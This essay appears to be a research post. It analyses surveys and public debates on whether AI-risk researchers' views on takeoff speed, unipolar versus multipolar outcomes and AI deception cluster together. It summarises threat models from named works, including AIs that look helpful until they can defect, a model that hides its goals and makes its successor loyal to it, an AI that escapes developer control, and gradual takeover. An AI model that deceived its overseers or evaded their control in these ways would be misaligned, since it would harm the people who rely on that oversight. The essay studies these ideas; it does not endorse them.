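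It says much less about whether beliefs about takeoff, polarity and deception cluster, since respondents never gave separate answers on those.

The "Superintelligence" scenario combines a fast takeoff with a single winner, and a single probability doesn't show what a researcher thinks of each. Suppose one researcher thinks a fast takeoff is 80% likely and would lead to a single winner 25% of the time, while another thinks a fast takeoff is 25% likely and would lead to a single winner 80% of the time. Both would give the scenario 20%, so the survey would have recorded them as agreeing even though they disagree sharply about both questions. Researchers who expected a fast takeoff with many competing systems had no scenario that clearly described their view, and some may have ended up under "other".

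The wordings don't mention deception, although the stories behind them involve it. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes influence-seeking AIs as trying to look good at the tasks people set them so that they stay online and gain control of resources. It also includes deception in the easy-to-measure scenario, where a robot told to cut crime makes crimes hard to report and then misleads everyone so that they don't close the loophole. Respondents who knew Christiano's essay may have read deception into one or both scenarios, while others may have gone by the wording alone. There is no way to tell how each respondent read them.

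Assuming a catastrophe also changes what the answers mean. Take a researcher who thinks a slow takeoff is 80% likely and would lead to catastrophe 2% of the time, while a fast one is 20% likely and would lead to catastrophe 30% of the time. Her probability that takeoff was fast, given that a catastrophe happened, is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.02} \approx 0.79$$

A researcher who expects a slow takeoff could answer the survey like someone who expects a fast one, so the survey didn't measure what people expect to happen.

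### Probabilities that add up to 100%

Even a correlation between two scenarios is hard to interpret, because people who divide 100% among several explanations have less left for the others when they give more to one. This pushes the correlations below zero even if people's opinions about the scenarios are unrelated.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in the simplest case. Let there be *k* options whose answers all vary by the same amount, with variance σ², and let every pair have the same correlation *r*. Everyone's answers add up to the same total, so the total has no variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of the *k* variances plus a term for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs:

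$$0 = k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With two options the correlation is −1, since each answer is just 100% minus the other. With the survey's six options it is −0.2.

So in a survey like this one, two scenarios with no special link between them would be expected to have a correlation of −0.2, not zero. A correlation of zero would mean that the same people tended to favour both, and 0.1, which sounds negligible, would be a moderate departure from that baseline of −0.2. Some of the correlations Clarke called weak may therefore have reflected real links between scenarios, while others may have reflected only the arithmetic.

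It isn't clear how strictly the total applied. The reported means add up to between 100% and 115%, and respondents could leave scenarios out. Clarke also acknowledged in reply to a reader that the scenarios overlapped. If some people's answers added up to more than 100%, the downward push would have been weaker than −0.2.

### Few respondents and uncertain answers

With 75 people, correlations between −0.23 and 0.23 can't be distinguished from zero. That range includes the −0.2 baseline, so the survey couldn't reliably separate "no special link" from "a slight tendency to favour both". The six options also make 15 pairs. If we treat the pairs as roughly independent, at least one would more likely than not fall outside the range by chance, even if all the true correlations were zero.

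Clarke and colleagues asked people not to estimate the probability of any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so some pairs probably had fewer than 75 respondents and therefore a wider range.

Clarke noted that the correlations could have been stronger without the one-hour rule. People who have spent little time on a scenario are probably the most likely to rely on their colleagues' views, so the rule may have excluded some of the answers that would best show a camp's influence. But these people may also answer almost at random, in which case including their answers would weaken the correlations. It's hard to know which effect would be larger.

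Even the answers respondents did give may be partly random, since their confidence was low. A respondent who took the survey again a month later might answer quite differently, and this random variation would be unrelated to her other answers. If it accounts for half the variance of each of two answers, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as only 0.25. The median confidence of 2 out of 6 doesn't measure this variation, but it suggests that the observed correlations understate the real ones.

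### How entry into the field distorts correlations

All the respondents had already decided that AI risk was worth working on. If their beliefs influenced that decision, those beliefs can correlate very differently among people in the field than among everyone who has considered the subject.

Suppose 200 people have thought about AI. Half expect a fast takeoff and half expect deception, and the two beliefs are unrelated, so 50 people fall into each of the four combinations. If everyone with at least one of these beliefs joins the field and nobody else does, 150 people join and the 50 who hold neither belief don't.

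Two thirds of these 150 expect a fast takeoff, two thirds expect deception and one third expect both. If the beliefs were still unrelated, 4/9 would expect both. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{2}{3}}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{-1/9}{2/9} = -0.5$$

Expecting a fast takeoff and worrying about deception are unrelated beliefs, but they have become strongly negatively correlated within the field. This is because anyone in the field who doesn't expect a fast takeoff must have joined out of worry about deception, and vice versa.

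Real entry rules are surely looser than this and may work in other ways. Every case in the table starts with the same 200 people and differs only in who joins.

| Who joins the field | Both beliefs | Fast takeoff only | Deception only | Neither | Correlation in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only people with at least one belief | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | −0.50 |
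| Half of those with neither belief, and everyone else | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | −0.17 |
| Half of those with exactly one belief, and everyone else | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.33 |

In the last row, selection creates clustering. This could happen if organisations preferred to hire people with familiar combinations of views.

Selection can also hide clustering that exists in the wider population. Suppose that 80 of the 200 people expect both fast takeoff and deception, 80 expect neither, 20 expect only fast takeoff and 20 expect only deception, which gives a correlation of 0.6. If only 5 of the 80 people with neither belief join the field, while everyone else does, the correlation inside it is zero. A survey of the field would then find no clustering, even though, among all 200, people who expected fast takeoff were far more likely to expect deception too.

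A correlation measured among working researchers can still accurately describe whether their beliefs cluster, whatever the cause. But using it to judge whether good arguments connect those beliefs is problematic.

Response rates raise a similar problem, because 60 of the 135 people invited didn't answer. Clarke and colleagues don't say how the responses were divided between organisations, so one group's views may have had more weight than its size justifies.

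### Full results and later surveys

In 2021 Clarke and colleagues said they might publish the full results later, and offered them on request in the meantime. They seem not to have published them. About twenty later posts and comments link to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the most recent from 2023, and none has a title that suggests a full release or a repeat of the survey. Outsiders can't easily publish the full results themselves, because respondents were promised that only the three organisers would see the raw answers.

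More recent surveys have tended to ask about other things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5%. This spread fits the earlier finding that specialists have no shared favourite. But an expert who worries about cyberattacks might expect any kind of takeoff, so the results don't show whether beliefs come in packages.

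Soon after the 2021 survey, a different group came closest to a direct measurement. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, collected separate ratings for takeoff speed, how widely advanced AI would be spread, and the danger of AI systems seeking influence. *AI Alternative Futures*, a worksheet from the same project, labels the last item "Influence-seeking and deception". Seventy-nine people rated how likely each possibility was, with the following averages.

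| Question | Average likelihood ratings |
|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow 33%; moderate and uncontrolled 55%; moderate and competitive 55%; fast 45% |
| Spread of advanced AI | Centralised 38%; multipolar 66%; decentralised 49% |
| Influence-seeking as a safety risk | 65% |

Kilian and colleagues took the low ratings for fast takeoff and centralised AI as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in the standard argument for AI risk. That may be true, but two low averages don't show that the same people doubted both.

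Their correlations don't settle the question either. For the broad comparison between topics, they first averaged each person's ratings within a topic, which discards the information needed to answer it. Someone who rates fast takeoff at 90% and the three alternatives at 10% each has an average of 30%, and so does someone who rates slow takeoff at 90% and the rest at 10%. Some of the resulting coefficients are as high as 0.994, which is hard to believe as a correlation between people's opinions and may instead describe how scores in the model vary together.

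Correlations between individual answers are more relevant. Kilian and colleagues report that most of the correlations among takeoff, spread and timelines were strong and in the expected direction. If these correlations are across respondents, people who thought a fast takeoff likely would, for instance, tend to think it unlikely that advanced AI was more than 40 years away. This is some support for clustering between takeoff and polarity. The comparison did not include deception.

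The questionnaire may have created some of the link. *Instructions*, a version of the form posted online, includes the word "multipolar" in its definition of a moderate, controlled takeoff. Anyone who read that definition and rated such a takeoff as likely was already partly endorsing a multipolar outcome. The question about deception was also an awkward fit, because it asked which safety problem would be the most prominent and dangerous. A respondent could rate deception highly and still expect researchers to solve it in time.

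The respondents were also more mixed than Clarke's. Kilian and colleagues sought out people at AI companies and universities, risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and users of online forums about AI alignment. Those with only basic knowledge gave widely scattered answers, which would blur any pattern among the specialists. Still, the individual responses include separate ratings from the same people on all three subjects, which the 2021 survey lacked. Anyone with access to them could directly compare the ratings for fast takeoff, centralised AI and deception, including for the experts alone.

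## What named researchers have said in public debates

Public debates sometimes show how a named researcher combines views on takeoff, polarity and deception, and why. The surveys mostly obscured this.

A researcher counts as expecting deception only if they expect an AI to hide its aims on purpose, not merely to go unnoticed.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson, 2008 to 2011

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether an AI could improve itself quickly enough to take over the world in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate they held in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm.

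Partway through the debate, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view as he understood it. In this account, a crude AI makes itself smarter, slowly at first, and then goes from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. Hardly anyone notices it until it is too powerful for anyone to contain, and its makers have no idea what its goals are unless they have carefully proved them.

This is an opponent's paraphrase, so Yudkowsky himself might have been less definite about the week. In a passage published by Econlib (2016), the writer, probably Yudkowsky, allows much more time. The writer would be "pretty shocked" if life were continuing as we know it two years after an AI passed a demanding test of every human ability that an hour's conversation can probe. The writer also distinguishes the length of takeoff from its starting date, and says the two don't correlate much.

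Hanson found the speed of takeoff the hardest part of Yudkowsky's account to believe. He explained that speed mattered so much because, on that account, takeoff would be far shorter than both the lead one team normally has over another and the time other teams need to react. A belief about polarity therefore follows from a belief about takeoff. Suppose AI ability doubles every year and the second-best team is three months behind. The leader is then about 19% ahead. If ability doubles every week instead, the same three months put the leader ahead by a factor of about 8,000.

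Hanson also thought that factors other than speed affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, and he had listed several two weeks earlier. The gap grows if early wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if competitors learn each other's secrets, share standards, need each other's products or own shares in each other. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less dominant winners than the origin of life did, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

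Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added more. For example, projects with different values have less reason to share what they learn, and an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs. He focused mostly on feedback, where a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. So the two men largely agreed on what would make an outcome unipolar, but disagreed about how large each factor would be.

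The 2011 debate was explicitly about polarity. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Hanson argued against it, pointing out that Edinburgh gained some advantage from being early to the Industrial Revolution but didn't take over the world. Farming spread about half by farmers expanding into new territory and half by their neighbours copying them.

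Yudkowsky replied that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and used little of what other projects had learned. He therefore compared them to species, whose members share genes only with each other, rather than to trading economies. Someone could accept this argument for a unipolar outcome and still expect a slow takeoff.

Hanson's view of takeoff is harder to classify. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents him as expecting a gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Yet Hanson told the 2011 audience that in each of the great past transitions, the world economy suddenly began to grow a hundred or more times faster. If an economy that doubles every fifteen years sped up a hundredfold, it would double about every eight weeks. That would be a fast takeoff by most standards, but the whole economy would take part in it.

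In a summary of his position quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson called it "quite unlikely" that one team could go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. He clearly rejected this combination of claims, but someone could do so because of the short time, the single team, or both. Most of Hanson's arguments were about the single team. He also told the audience that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody ought to be working on the possibility.

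### A powerful AI and a hostile one

The 2008 posts also include a short exchange in which Yudkowsky distinguished an AI's dominance from its unfriendliness. In the first version of his list, Hanson had used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor severely dominate all the others. Yudkowsky objected that his own use of the word referred to an AI's ultimate values and final behavior. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could be perfectly friendly if it didn't run around killing people or telling them what to do. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence.

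Yudkowsky separated the question of whether one AI would dominate from the question of whether it would be hostile, though he expected both by default. In later posts he defended the idea of a single dominant AI, provided people had built it with the right values. Hanson warned that if new AIs can't easily take over the world, projects that announce plans to do so could provoke serious conflict for nothing.

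Deception is mostly missing from this part of the debate. In Hanson's summary, the early AI goes unnoticed because it is weak, and he doesn't suggest that it is hiding. Its makers can't infer its goals from its early behaviour, but that could also be true of an AI that never tried to mislead anyone.

Hanson came close to discussing deception when he asked whether an AI's creators could see what it wanted by slowing its growth as it approached human level. That would work only if the AI's behaviour during the slowdown revealed its aims, and a deceptive AI would hide them. So a belief that AIs would be deceptive would have supported Yudkowsky's case, because deception would remove one of the benefits of a slower takeoff.

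### The conversations of 2021

Yudkowsky discussed these questions again in 2021 with people who shared far more of his worries than Hanson did. Bensinger edited the chat logs and posted them as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The logs begin with the difficulty of alignment and then cover many other topics. Ngo and Christiano were two of the main people Yudkowsky talked with. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, also took part.

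According to MIRI (2021), one of the sessions began with Yudkowsky responding live to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate. He concluded that AI would transform the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because systems weaker than superintelligence would already be transforming it.

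Yudkowsky called this way of putting it disingenuous. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually think AI's large effects are further from the present, even if those effects come earlier relative to superintelligence.

Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff" concerns what happens before the economy starts doubling every year. Someone who expects a slow takeoff in this sense could still expect AI to go from the level of a good researcher to far beyond any human within months, which would be fast by the definition used here.

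Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their discussion looking for something to bet on. One reader complained that Christiano had made almost no arguments, and another explained that Christiano had been describing what each of them believed so that they could find a bet. Takeoff is suited to betting because benchmark scores and past technologies provide trends to argue over. In October 2021 Yudkowsky noted a small piece of evidence in Christiano's favour. Two weeks later he said that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, contradicted Christiano's view of current AI if the report was true. It's harder to think of a similar result that would have been evidence, at the time, about how many AIs would eventually share power.

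According to Issawiki's summary, *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended recursive self-improvement and consequentialism (choosing actions for their results) as useful abstractions for the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least much messier to apply. Recursive self-improvement is a reason to expect a fast takeoff. Consequentialism is a reason to expect deception, because an AI that plans for results would see the benefit of hiding its plans. Someone who doubts both ideas, as Ngo does, might therefore consider both fast takeoff and deception less likely, although the summary doesn't report that Ngo did.

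Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, had advanced much faster and earlier than his 2008 arguments to Hanson had suggested. He now expected a different route to powerful AI, but still expected it to end in an abrupt takeoff.

Cotra set out a fuller scenario the following year in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. In it, a company trains a model by rewarding behaviour that human raters like. The model learns that behaving well when observed is the best way to score highly. The company then runs thousands of copies of it to do research, and the copies eventually take control. The scenario clearly involves deception, but whether it is unipolar or multipolar depends on whether the copies count as one AI or many.

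### Many AIs, with and without deception

The clearest example of a mixed set of beliefs predates these conversations. Christiano opened *What failure looks like* (2019) by saying that failure would probably not match the stereotype of a single malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

Half of the essay describes the influence-seeking AIs that Clarke and colleagues used as a scenario in their survey. People catch and correct the clumsy ones, which leaves the ones that are better at appearing helpful. These spread through companies, governments and armies over years. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes it hard for people to keep control, and a system that had behaved well now has more to gain by defecting. One failure makes the next more likely, until people can't recover.

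Christiano's position combined a slow takeoff, many AIs and covert influence-seeking. The argument for expecting deception doesn't depend on there being a single AI, or on a takeoff too fast for people to follow. A slow takeoff helps deceptive AIs in one way, because it gives society longer to become dependent on them.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how many AIs could cause a catastrophe without needing to deceive anyone. In its main story, companies automate their management one after another because those that do so outcompete the rest. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and no single company can stop without losing out to competitors. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive. Everyone can see this happening, but it's hard to say which AI is to blame.

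The "Flash economy" is a faster version of this story. By telling similar stories at two speeds, Critch separated takeoff speed from polarity. He argues that competition among many systems can be fatal at either speed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and five co-authors, takes a similar position. It argues that economies and states look after people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people in one role after another, the paper argues, that dependence fades and people lose the means to insist on their own interests, even if no AI seizes power or lies about its goals.

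Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave roughly the same answers but drew a very different conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They treated deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on. They also opposed policies that would concentrate control of AI, so they certainly prefer a world with many holders of power and seem to expect one.

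Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the same answers as Narayanan and Kapoor, which are slow, multipolar and not deceptive. But Kulveit and colleagues see a route to existential catastrophe, while Narayanan and Kapoor see a manageable technology. This is some evidence against the idea that a general level of worry explains people's answers, because Kulveit and colleagues are alarmed and still give the less frightening answer to all three questions.

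Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed an analogy that supports several of Yudkowsky's beliefs. Yudkowsky often compares training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope replied that evolution selected genes, while people get their values largely from learning during their lives. He thought AI training was more like this learning. If he is right, evolution is a poor reason to expect AIs to have alien goals, and an AI without such goals would have little reason to deceive people.

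The comparison with human evolution had also been part of the case for a fast takeoff. In 2011 Yudkowsky said the underlying question was whether the next big change would look more like the rise of human intelligence or the Industrial Revolution. If the analogy fails, his case on takeoff might therefore be weaker, as well as his case on deception. The analogy matters much less for polarity.

### The familiar package in 2025

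*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, comes closest to the combination of beliefs that people have in mind when they talk about camps. It is a fictional account of the next few years, centred on a leading American company. In 2027 the company's AIs take over most of its research, and within months they are far better at it than people. One model hides goals that its developers didn't intend.

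In this scenario, speed makes deception easier. The AIs work too quickly and in ways too complicated for their human overseers to follow. The company relies on the misaligned model to help design its successor, which gives the model a chance to make that successor loyal to it. The scenario is harder to classify on polarity. One company is ahead throughout, but a Chinese rival also has a powerful, misaligned AI, and in the worse of the two endings the American and Chinese AIs make a deal.

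Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its central argument is that current training methods give AIs goals nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such goals would defeat humanity. They illustrate this with a story about a single AI that conceals its thinking, escapes its developers' control and spreads. The argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. They expect humanity to lose whether the AI needs a week or several years to become superintelligent.

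In 2008, by contrast, Yudkowsky relied heavily on the speed of takeoff to explain why one AI would win. He later kept that conclusion but relied less on speed to support it. We would expect this from someone who had several separate reasons for the conclusion, though a critic might say he settled on the conclusion first and then looked for reasons. We can't tell from his publications alone which explanation is right.

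### Capable and evil

In an interview recorded in December 2025, Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked Shah about two of the beliefs in one question. He asked whether one generation of models could turn out to be much more capable than the last, or much more evil, without anyone expecting it.

Shah, who by then led AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, thought an unexpected jump in capability was pretty unlikely, because AI development has so far been fairly smooth. One can roughly predict a company's progress from how much computing power and labour it will use. But he thought a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes in post-training, the last stage of training, can have big effects on it. A safety argument that relies on a model not being evil therefore needs new tests before each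 release.

Shah only partly agreed that a gradual takeoff would let people see bad intentions emerge gradually. He expected people to anticipate many problems, since they can already work on overseeing superhuman systems, but he did not think smooth progress in AI systems' capabilities guaranteed smooth changes in their goals.

He also had separate reasons for each belief. On takeoff, he expected the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so years would pass between the first automation of research and a full intelligence explosion. He compared most present AI to a microscope, which makes researchers more productive but doesn't add more of them. In his view, explosive growth would need something more like a new population of researchers that companies could copy at will.

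He based his argument about deception on the length of the tasks used in training. Developers train AIs by trial and error on tasks that last a week at most, so he thought the natural prediction was that models learn to grab rewards in the short term. A model would have a reason to deceive if it had an ambition that takes years to fulfil. He saw no compelling argument that models will acquire such an ambition by default, but he thought it plausible enough to work on.

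One of these two arguments could easily weaken without the other. If developers began training AIs on year-long tasks, Shah would have less reason to doubt deception but just as much reason to expect early researchers to be expensive.

### The debates of November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher now at Google DeepMind. Patel found that they agreed more than he had expected.

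Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed most about a "software-only singularity". Erdil described this as AIs getting better at AI research while the supply of computer chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, with the feedback continuing long enough to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He gave that a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

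These numbers reflect views on both takeoff and timelines, so Erdil could think a software-only singularity is quite likely in the 2040s and still give a low number for the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. In April 2025, the first heading of an interview that he and Tamay Besiroglu gave to Patel put AGI another three decades away. AGI and full automation aren't necessarily the same thing, but his expected date seems to have moved much earlier without him adopting Kokotajlo's view of takeoff.

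Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. If they did, he thought, progress would probably accelerate a great deal, and many of AI's present weaknesses would disappear. Misaligned AIs would then probably be in charge within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially.

Patel named a separate crux: how well we should expect future AIs to treat us, and how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. The second part depends on how likely deception is, because niceness today is weak evidence if a misaligned AI would act nice until it no longer had to. People can think such deception likely or unlikely whichever view they hold of the software-only singularity.

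Participants also discussed the idea that misalignment would slow down recursive self-improvement, because a company that can't trust its AIs' research has to spend time checking it. If so, misaligned AI and a fast takeoff would be less likely to occur together, contrary to what the familiar package of views suggests.

Christiano had appeared on the same podcast eleven days earlier, where he estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His main short-term worry was that companies are automating AI development. He thought it quite likely that during a rapid intelligence explosion people would become unable to control the systems they were producing.

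In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that, except for the timing, the world Christiano described was remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. But it doesn't sound like the slow takeoff Christiano defended in 2018. He may have changed his mind about takeoff, or he may always have expected a rapid last stage and now think that it is close. His old definition of a slow takeoff allows for the second possibility.

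He emphasizes theft more than *AI 2027* does. He thinks security at the leading companies is too weak to stop somebody from stealing a superintelligence, or the methods for making one. If he's right, a fast takeoff might not leave the strongest AI with only one project. This is much like Hanson's point about leaks, but unlike Hanson, he expects the intelligence explosion to be rapid.

Erdil has been less explicit about polarity. The topic list for an Epoch AI podcast with Erdil and Matthew Barnett includes moving from stories about a "single AGI" to economic forces and decentralised agents. That suggests a multipolar view, but a topic list is weak evidence of what either man believes.

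### Counting the combinations

In the table, "not stated" means only that the statements described above don't settle the answer. The person may well have given one elsewhere.

| Researcher | Takeoff | Polarity | Deception | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Fast (2008) | Unipolar (2008, 2011) | Yes (2025) | Hanson and Yudkowsky; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Hanson | Unclear (2011) | Multipolar (2011) | Not stated | Hanson and Yudkowsky |
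| Christiano | Slow (2019); perhaps fast (2026) | Multipolar (2019) | Yes (2019) | *What failure looks like*; Patel |
| Ngo | Not stated; doubts about self-improvement (2021) | Not stated | Not stated | Issawiki |
| Critch | Slow, with a fast variant (2021) | Multipolar (2021) | Not needed (2021) | *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* |
| Cotra | Not stated | Unclear: many copies of one model (2022) | Yes (2022) | *Without specific countermeasures* |
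| Pope | Not stated | Not stated | Probably not (2023, inferred) | *My Objections* |
| Kulveit and co-authors | Slow (2025) | Multipolar (2025) | Not needed (2025) | *Gradual Disempowerment* |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors | Fast (2025) | Mostly unipolar (2025) | Yes (2025) | *AI 2027* |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow (2025) | Multipolar (2025, inferred) | Treatable (2025) | *AI as Normal Technology* |
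| Soares | Either (2025) | Unipolar (2025) | Yes (2025) | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Shah | Slow (2025) | Not stated | Possible, not the default (2025) | Wiblin |
| Erdil | Fast unlikely within three years (2026) | Multipolar (inferred) | Not stated | Patel; Epoch AI |

Six of the thirteen rows have a usable answer to all three questions, and they fill three of the eight combinations:

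- fast, unipolar and deceptive (Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and co-authors);
- slow, multipolar and deceptive (Christiano in 2019);
- slow, multipolar and not deceptive (Critch, Kulveit and co-authors, Narayanan and Kapoor).

Critch's "Flash economy" fits a fourth combination (fast, multipolar and not deceptive), if a variant of a story counts. Nobody in the table clearly holds any of the other four, three of which are unipolar. Kokotajlo comes closest to a slow, unipolar outcome in his earlier description of a gradual takeoff that one system wins, but he presented it only as a possibility.

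Of the six researchers, those who expect a fast takeoff all expect a unipolar outcome, and the rest expect a slow takeoff and many AIs. Researchers in the second group disagree with each other about deception. If each answer is scored as 0 or 1, the correlation is 1 between takeoff and polarity, and 0.71 between deception and either of the others.

All of that difference comes from Christiano. Without him, the three beliefs would correlate perfectly. If his 2026 statements on takeoff were used instead and counted as fast, takeoff and deception would correlate perfectly, and polarity would be the belief least correlated with the other two. The 2019 coding seems better because all three answers come from a single essay, but a ranking that one person can overturn deserves little weight. The more robust finding is that prominent researchers have defended mixed combinations of these beliefs in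 detail.

### Who gets into the record

Correlations among debaters would be suspect even in a much larger sample, because organisers choose guests who disagree. If two guests disagree on each of two questions, their answers will have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, whatever the rest of the field thinks. Picking one guest from each end of the field makes the beliefs look more strongly correlated than they are.

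Some debaters also look for disagreements during the debate itself. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate held that August in which Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the safety organisation Resolution, took turns stating beliefs that they suspected the other would reject. Each raised his hand higher the more strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first claimed that current human institutions cannot align a superintelligence, and Irving raised his hand high. This method finds cruxes efficiently, but it leaves out whatever the two agree on.

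The same few people also appear repeatedly. Yudkowsky debated in 2008, 2011, 2021 and 2026. Jane Street planned a panel for October 2026 to revisit its 2011 debate, according to a sponsor's notice in Patel (2026, *Noam Brown*). The panel's four members included Kokotajlo and Erdil, who met again on Patel's podcast the following month. Several rows in the table also represent documents with more than one author. A co-author may have signed *AI 2027* or *Gradual Disempowerment* because the scenario seemed worth describing, without thinking it the most likely.

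Patel opened the November debate by misstating Kokotajlo's position, saying Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him straight away. He thought we would probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down, but he didn't think we would probably all be dead by then.

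## Whether workplace and profession predict beliefs about AI risk

Debate organisers often choose speakers who disagree with each other, so the views of well-known debaters can't show whether colleagues generally think alike. Surveys that record people's employers or professions offer a better test. If beliefs cluster by camp, knowing where someone works should help predict their beliefs about takeoff, polarity and deception.

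Most of these surveys measured only how worried people were. An exercise at DeepMind came closest to covering all three beliefs, but everyone who took part had the same employer.

### MIRI and the other organisations

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) has the most detailed figures on employers. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied.

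In both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The cause was too little technical safety research in question 1, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended in question 2. Neither question mentioned takeoff, polarity or deception. Question 2 is roughly about misaligned AI, but someone could give a high probability whether they expected the AI to hide its aims or to pursue them openly.

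Only 27 respondents named an employer. The averages below come from the anonymised spreadsheet of answers.

| Employer | People | Average, question 1 | Average, question 2 | Range, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 66–98% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 6–50% |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 10 | 19% | 27% | 10–56% |
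| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 2–30% |
| Not given | 16 | 33% | 45% | 3–95% |

A 17th person who named no employer answered with ranges (10–50% and 10–90%).

All five people at MIRI gave higher answers to question 2 than anyone who named a different employer. The lowest answer at MIRI was 66%, and the highest from the other group was 63%. The groups overlap on question 1, where one person at MIRI gave only 26%. The forum user who had guessed an average of about 50% for MIRI was right that it would be high, but guessed too low.

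To see how much an employer's name helps, imagine guessing each of the 27 answers to question 2. If you always guess the overall average of 37%, your typical miss is 27 percentage points. If you guess the average for each person's employer instead, it falls to 17 points. Measured in squared misses, the improvement is

$$1-\frac{\sum(\text{answer}-\text{employer's average})^2}{\sum(\text{answer}-\text{overall average})^2}=1-\frac{7{,}592}{19{,}493}\approx 0.61$$

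An improvement of 61% is large. If employers made no difference, sorting 27 people into five groups would still give an improvement of only about 15%, because the average of a small group always fits its own members a little too well.

Nearly all the improvement comes from MIRI, though. Among the other 22 people, using employers' averages improves the guesses by 11%, slightly less than the 14% expected by chance. Leaving out the most extreme group after seeing the answers makes the other groups look more alike, but the survey shows no sign that people at OpenAI, FHI, Open Philanthropy and CHAI differed in how worried they were, beyond the ordinary differences between individuals.

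The groups are also tiny. One more MIRI researcher who answered 20% would have cut MIRI's average from 80% to 70%. CHAI's average comes from two people, one of whom wrote that a change of mood could easily move the answer by tens of percentage points. MIRI had 17 people on the invitation list, and those who replied may have been unusually worried. Bensinger also suggested that knowing the person asking was from MIRI and thought the risk was high might have influenced respondents.

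Profession seems to matter less than employer here. The 26 respondents who did only technical safety research averaged 42% on question 2, and the 10 who did only governance or strategy work averaged 32%. Excluding the four technical researchers from MIRI lowers the technical average to 36%, which removes more than half of the gap.

Even the people at MIRI didn't obviously hold the same set of beliefs. One, who gave 98% and 96%, thought developers would be expecting something other than "instant death", which suggests a fast takeoff. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, worried that alignment might always make AI less capable, so that competition would lead to disaster. That sounds more like a world with several rival projects. Both comments are too short to be sure what either person believed.

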